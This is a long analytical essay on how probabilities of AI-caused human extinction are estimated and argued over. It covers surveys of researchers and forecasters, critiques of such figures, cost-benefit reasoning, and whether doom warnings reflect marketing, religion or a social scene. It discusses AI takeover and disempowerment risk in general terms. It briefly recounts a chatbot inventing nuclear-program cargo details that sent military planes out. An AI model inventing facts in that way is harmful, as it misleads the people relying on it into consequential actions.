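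Being skilled at building AI also doesn't mean someone is familiar with the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and only about a fifth had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Doomers can take this as evidence that understanding the argument makes people worry. But people who already worry are more likely to read about it, and critics who reject the theory may see no reason to learn its vocabulary.

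Who is asked matters at least as much as what they know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a version of the 2023 question with the word "unimpeded" added. Their median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure, probably mainly because people who are worried about extinction are more likely to attend such an event.

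*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. The models had probably learned from much the same text, including reports of surveys like this one, so their agreement adds almost no evidence.

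### What happened when forecasters tried to persuade one another

People answering a survey give their views before anyone has challenged them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars) spent months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds. The organizers paid participants for persuading others as well as for good forecasts.

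The results, published in 2023, included estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI specialist put it at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Among the specialists, a quarter gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. The organizers reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. They later found that many of the disagreements came from different worldviews that extended well beyond AI.

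One argument for trusting the superforecasters is that specialists often forecast less accurately than people trained in forecasting. But both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it about 9%. Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025. This is a good reason to discount the superforecasters' estimate of how soon AI will become powerful, but a weaker reason to discount their estimate of extinction, which also depends on what goals powerful AI would have and whether people could stop it.

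Newer expert panels mostly consider outcomes other than doom. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in three rounds of questions for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study. Experts in such a study see the group's answers between rounds and can revise their own. They thought that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so an event could qualify without threatening civilization.

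If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts may have put the overall chance lower, but by the end of 2030 everyone will know whether their figures were wildly wrong. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 that quickly.

Even professional forecasters can lose track of what a percentage refers to. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert on its newer panel, which covers AI progress, saw a 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030. The panel had actually predicted what share of its own members would later choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. The institute corrected its report after readers noticed the mistake.

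In a survey before a summit in February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk gave much higher figures than most researchers. Their median estimate was for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, although AI was the main concern of many respondents.

| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
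| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| 59 people at an existential risk summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Roughly the same as for the 2023 researchers | About 50% |

The table shows that anyone who wants a particular answer can find a reasonably qualified group whose estimate matches it or comes close. The 5% estimate is in the middle of the table, but that doesn't show that it is right.

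### Are the figures only feelings?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" and think governments should disregard them altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters of an AI catastrophe can only ask people to trust their judgment, because they have neither similar past cases nor tested physics to draw on.

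Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate the probability of rare events. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the exact probability of everything, and another gives the same forecasts except that she never goes below 1%. She would give a one-in-a-million disaster 10,000 times its true probability, which would be a terrible mistake if the disaster were extinction. Her record would hardly suffer, because if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%, and answering 1% to those questions lowers her score very little.

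Forecasting competitions often use a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. For a lowest permitted forecast of ε, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the number of questions needed to reveal the better forecaster is roughly

*N* ≈ 1 / ε<sup>4</sup>

If ε is 0.01, that is 100 million questions. With another common score, based on the square of the error, they get a trillion and conclude that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration in practice.

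That conclusion is too strong, because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. Luck in which questions each forecaster gets then hides most of the difference between them. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough with the logarithmic score. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Researchers could run a test of that size on, say, bank failures and rare accidents. But someone good at predicting bank failures may know nothing about superintelligence, so the more basic problem, the lack of similar cases, remains.

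Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They add that a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause within the AI safety community. They don't examine reasons for underestimation in the same detail. They justify this by arguing that people who want governments to restrict freedom should have to prove their case, and that a democracy shouldn't impose such limits based on a guess that reasonable people can reject.

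Readers may not even learn much from the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. They thought that figure was about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

### Can governments decide without an estimate?

Defenders of p(doom) reply that a government has to decide what to do about AI anyway, and that its decision will imply something about the risk. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if the government does nothing, *r* the fraction of that risk a policy would remove, *L* the loss in a catastrophe and *C* the cost of the policy. The policy is worth its cost if

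*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a long halt to AI development would do 2% as much harm as a catastrophe and cut the risk of one in half. The halt would be worthwhile if *p*, the probability of catastrophe without it, were above 4%. An official who opposes the halt but refuses to estimate *p* is acting as though it were below 4%, and the refusal makes that assumption harder to question.

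This seems right to the extent that costs and benefits decide the matter, but it doesn't make the available estimates better. In this example, the median researcher would favor the halt and the median participant in either half of the tournament would oppose it, so the choice of experts would settle the policy. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense for a wide range of estimates. If outside testing of AI models cost 0.1% as much as a catastrophe and halved the risk, it would be worthwhile at any *p* above 0.2%. Specialists and superforecasters could then agree on the tests without settling their dispute about extinction.

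A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a prediction without a reference class when they write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. They can defend it with arguments about particular policies, but doomers can do the same for their predictions.

Another reader argued that many p(doom)s may be low because the forecasters expect people to take the danger seriously, which is a problem for both sides. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, the estimated chance of disaster might be close to zero because forecasters assumed that a mission to deflect it would succeed. It would be absurd to cancel the mission because of that estimate. For policy, it would be more useful to ask each forecaster for two estimates, one with a given policy and one without it.

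### How long would it take to find out who is right?

Suppose one person gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, another gives it 0.1%, and both think the risk is the same every year. Five years then pass without a catastrophe. The first person gave this a probability of 0.9<sup>1/2</sup>, or about 94.9%, and the second gave it 0.999<sup>1/2</sup>, or about 99.95%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

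0.9995 / 0.9487 ≈ 1.05

By Bayes' rule, five uneventful years therefore favor the second person by only about 5%. Someone who first thought the two equally likely to be right would now give the second person a 51% chance. It would take nearly 290 uneventful years to favor the second person by 20 to 1, and if the first person is right, humanity would probably be dead long before then.

Most doomers expect the risk to rise as AI becomes more capable, which would make early years without a catastrophe even less informative. Someone who thinks the danger begins only with superintelligence expects no extinction before it arrives, and so does the least worried critic.

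Bolder predictions are easier to test. If Marcus Williams gives extinction a 70% chance within three years, provided nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown, then three such years without extinction would favor the person with the 0.1% estimate by more than three to one. But if governments did act during that time, the forecast's condition would not be met, and both people could say they had been right.

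## Is the view a product of marketing, religion or temperament?

Nobody can yet check an estimate of the risk of extinction, so anyone who hears one has to decide how much to trust the person who gave it. Many critics say that person deserves little trust, and they explain why people believe the argument for doom instead of rebutting it. Some say the warnings help AI companies make money. Others say the view is really a religion, or that it spread through a small circle of friends with unusual habits of thought.

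### Do warnings of doom help to sell AI?

In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (April 2023), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about panics over technology, summed up the commercial explanation as "The paranoia is the marketing." She cited the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who had argued that alarm about disinformation on Facebook was good for Facebook, because advertisers would love a machine that could "persuade anyone of anything". By the same reasoning, a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Serazio (2026) made the point again after Jacob Coxon's resignation, writing in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails."

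Serazio, a professor of communication, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both hoping to sell shares to the public, and that investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since an open letter called for a pause in March 2023. So the warnings didn't scare investors away. It's harder to show that they attracted any, because ChatGPT's success would also explain the money. Serazio's own study of more than 70 television commercials for AI also doesn't fit the marketing theory well, since it found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Companies seem to promise convenience in their paid advertising, so talk of extinction is more likely to appeal to investors and recruits than to customers.

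In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport calls these warnings "doom trolling". He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their own warnings, they must stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe them, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

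This leaves out the possibility that a company believes both that AI could kill everyone and that stopping alone would leave the work to more careless rivals. Ford could protect its own customers by halting production, whatever other carmakers did, but an AI company that halts can't protect anyone from a rival's superintelligence. This reasoning is suspiciously convenient for a company that wants to carry on, and it may be wrong, but people can sincerely believe it.

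Another version of the commercial explanation is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) retells a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to research the cargo of a Chinese ship. The chatbot invented parts for a nuclear weapons program, and military planes had taken off to help intercept the ship before officials realized the mistake. The case doesn't show that fear of superintelligence makes people neglect such dangers. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that idea in experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

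Critics also suspect AI companies of wanting rules that would shut out competitors. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, considers this a more immediate danger than the machines. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for making AI more secretive and concentrating it in fewer hands. By contrast, Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, describes Dario Amodei's September proposals, such as giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, as "relatively toothless". Both complaints could be true, because a rule that costs a rich company little can still ruin a small one.

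### Alexander's reply

In October 2026 Alexander answered all these theories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calling them "clearly false". He argued that independent experts are just as worried as company employees, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

The 2024 survey is good evidence that many independent experts take the risk seriously, because most of the researchers in it are academics with no company affiliation. Yoshua Bengio, who said he regretted his life's work, had no major AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton did work for Google, but he left in 2023 to speak more freely. A critic can reply that academics may have absorbed the industry's story. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry imposed this story on everyone else and now seems to believe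 it. But Ball also mentions Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argued that AI could be this dangerous in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

Alexander's point about company leaders is strongest for Amodei. In October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry, Amodei discussed at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others how to deal with the danger. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped AI organizations could be made to cooperate. So he didn't invent the idea of a coordinated slowdown in 2026 to raise the value of his shares. The dates are weaker evidence for other leaders. Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, and Sam Altman's best-known early warnings date from 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. Neither company had much to sell then, but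 both needed money and researchers.

Alexander also argues that alarming the public would be a poor marketing plot. Companies with dangerous products usually hide the danger, as one of Newport's readers pointed out that oil companies did with climate change. The warnings of September 2026 also led to a bill in Congress that would ban superintelligence, which a sales campaign would be unlikely to seek. A company that wanted only to advertise its product's power could talk about curing cancer. This is the weakest of Alexander's points, though, because companies do make foolish plans, and a message that alarms the public might impress investors.

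He makes a convincing case against a deliberate plot, but the more careful critics don't allege one. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger speak in good faith. Karpf, in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), says that such people "do believe what they are saying". Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

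Sincere belief can serve a commercial interest. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists sincerely supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. The bootleggers' profits didn't make alcohol any less harmful.

Seymour explains how this could work in AI. If people believe that somebody will build a dangerous machine, they may conclude that a responsible company should build it first, so "the risk is the justification". Investors can fund founders who already think this way, so they don't need to find liars. This is the best version of the commercial explanation, but it accounts only for warnings that end with a reason to keep building. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut the work down, and no AI company can make money from that.

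### Does the view have the form of a religion?

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote that "AI doomism" was becoming "indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion". Some of the people he had in mind do hold ceremonies. Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* describes a December gathering of nearly 500 people in Berkeley. Raymond Arnold, who founded the festival, told them, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Most of those attending belonged to the rationalist community, which grew up around the forum LessWrong and tries to correct common errors in human thinking.

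The comparison with religion even extends to something like hell. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* describes a LessWrong post about a future AI that would forever torture anyone who had heard of it and failed to help create it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea, and the usual argument for doom doesn't depend on it.

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) makes the most systematic comparison between AI warnings and religious stories about the end of the world. Many Jewish and Christian stories of this kind go through the same stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a crisis that threatens everyone, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, superintelligence often plays the Antichrist, a deceiver who seems kind, and the few engineers who can solve alignment play the savior. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for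 policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

The conclusion doesn't follow, because an accurate warning about a real asteroid would fit the same pattern. One of Thelot's examples of a non-religious rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. The pattern also fits AI only loosely. Thelot draws the utopia from the views of people who expect superintelligence to go well, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares forecast that everybody dies, including the believers.

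Thelot also cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates predicted for the apocalypse. Every date that has passed was wrong, though nobody would be alive to read the list if one had been right. The record is still a good reason to ask for strong evidence from anyone who predicts the end of the world. But many of those predictions rested on scripture or private revelation, which outsiders can't check, whereas they can examine the argument about AI step by step.

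Barnett and colleagues use the word "theology" more precisely, to describe Yudkowsky and Soares's method of building elaborate theories about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist and supporting them with abstract reasoning and allegory. They wouldn't apply it to the belief that the Earth is flat, because that belief starts from observation, however badly interpreted. This is a criticism of the argument, closely related to the charge that it is unfalsifiable, and doomers have to answer it with evidence. Barnett and colleagues also warn that it would be unfair to dismiss everything Yudkowsky and Soares say by "simply calling them religious leaders".

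### Did the belief spread among friends?

Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, traces the loudest warnings to one internet subculture about 25 years old. Its members work at AI companies, safety institutes and the charities that fund them, and many are one another's friends or lovers. Duncan calls this "a social scene" and doesn't think its members are conspiring. Karpf goes further, writing that practically the whole AI safety community is also part of the rationalist community, and that its members have talked one another into extreme conclusions.

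Karpf exaggerates the community's reach. Hinton and Bengio became known for building neural networks, and neither started worrying because of a Berkeley social circle. Karpf's explanation is more convincing for people who entered the field because of Yudkowsky's writing and now work mostly with others who did the same. Someone whose job, friends and marriage all depend on such a group would find it painful to decide the group is wrong.

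Temperament may matter as well. Leslie (2025), who admires much about the rationalists, says in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley* that they value following every chain of reasoning to its conclusion, even an uncomfortable one. Most people assume there was a mistake in the reasoning when a conclusion sounds absurd. A person who keeps going will sometimes notice a real danger years before others do, and sometimes become certain of an imaginary one. The trait helps explain why rationalists took up the subject early, but it doesn't show whether they were right to do so.

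### When does the origin of a belief matter?

Judging a claim true or false by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The German chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake that seized its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but later experiments confirmed that benzene molecules are rings. Similarly, even if every doomer belonged to a cult, that would not make any step of the argument for doom stronger or weaker.

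The origin of a claim does matter when listeners have to rely on someone's word. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic can check how far its researchers have got with alignment, so when Hubinger says they have no plan for superintelligence, people have to ask whether he is honest and in a position to know. Ball is right to complain that reporters seldom asked this. By Bayes' rule, a warning, like a chatbot's behavior, is evidence of danger only to the extent that it is more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't.

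If a researcher would give a warning 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, the warning should multiply a listener's odds that the danger is real by four. If money or faith would lead the researcher to give the warning 80% of the time in either case, it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous or that it is safe.

Friendship between the people giving warnings also makes their agreement weaker evidence. If each person's opinion alone would double the odds that a conclusion is true, ten people who reach it independently multiply the odds by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, but ten people only double the odds if nine of them copied the tenth. AI researchers fall somewhere between these extremes, and nobody has measured where.

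Testimony deserves more trust when the speaker gives something up to offer it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although Alexander reports that this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon gave up shares as well. Karpf expected him to find another well-paid job in AI safety within a week, but someone mainly interested in money would probably have waited two months for the shares. These sacrifices are good evidence that both men are sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right, since people have given up far more for religions that contradict one another.

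The same test applies to the doomers' critics. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. Marc Andreessen invests in AI companies, and the founders of Mechanize open their essay by saying that critics accuse their work of endangering the world. All of them could lose money if governments acted on the doomers' advice, so their reassurances alone are weak evidence. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called the alarm over Coxon a "psy-op", according to Duncan. Within a week, Legum reports, Musk said of the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI, "I think we should believe them."

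Critics' arguments should be judged separately from their financial interests. The objection to comparing AI training with evolution, for example, is equally good whether or not the person making it has a financial stake in AI. Steven Pinker has no obvious stake of that kind, though like Yudkowsky he has years of public statements to defend.

### Did the doomers speed up the AI race?

The philosopher Émile P. Torres argues in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* that no group has done more than the doomers to accelerate the race to build AGI. In 2006 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the promise and dangers of advanced AI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010. Hassabis then asked Peter Thiel, another co-founder of the conference, for money to start DeepMind, and Thiel gave him $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype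 who considers AI the biggest risk of the century, invested in DeepMind the next year and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic in 2021. Altman has written that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, but there is strong evidence that doomers helped start these companies. Safety research also helped the companies. To make models safer, Paul Christiano helped develop a way of training them on human ratings, and OpenAI later used this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

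Torres's claim that there would probably be no AI race today without the doomers is hard to establish. Researchers at Google invented the design behind modern language models in 2017, and companies were already making fast chips for video games. Somebody would probably have combined the two on a large scale eventually. The doomers may have brought the race forward by several years, or by only a few months.

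The doomers' part in starting the AI race, however large, isn't a reason to think the danger is imaginary. If they are right about the danger, helping to start the race was a terrible mistake, and if they are wrong, it may have done little harm. Torres compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain. The passengers have good reason to choose another captain, but they still have to deal with the hole. The doomers' record is relevant to whether governments should follow their plans, because it suggests they can misjudge the effects of their own actions.

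The dispute continues over what worried people should do now. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, prefers a worldwide pause. If that proves impossible, he wants companies that take alignment seriously to stay ahead of the others, then stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead for safety research. He calls this plan dangerous but can't think of a better one. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that in practice it amounts to accelerating because "we are the good guys". Alexander's plan differs from that only if the leading company stops in time, despite close competitors and the fortune it could make by continuing.
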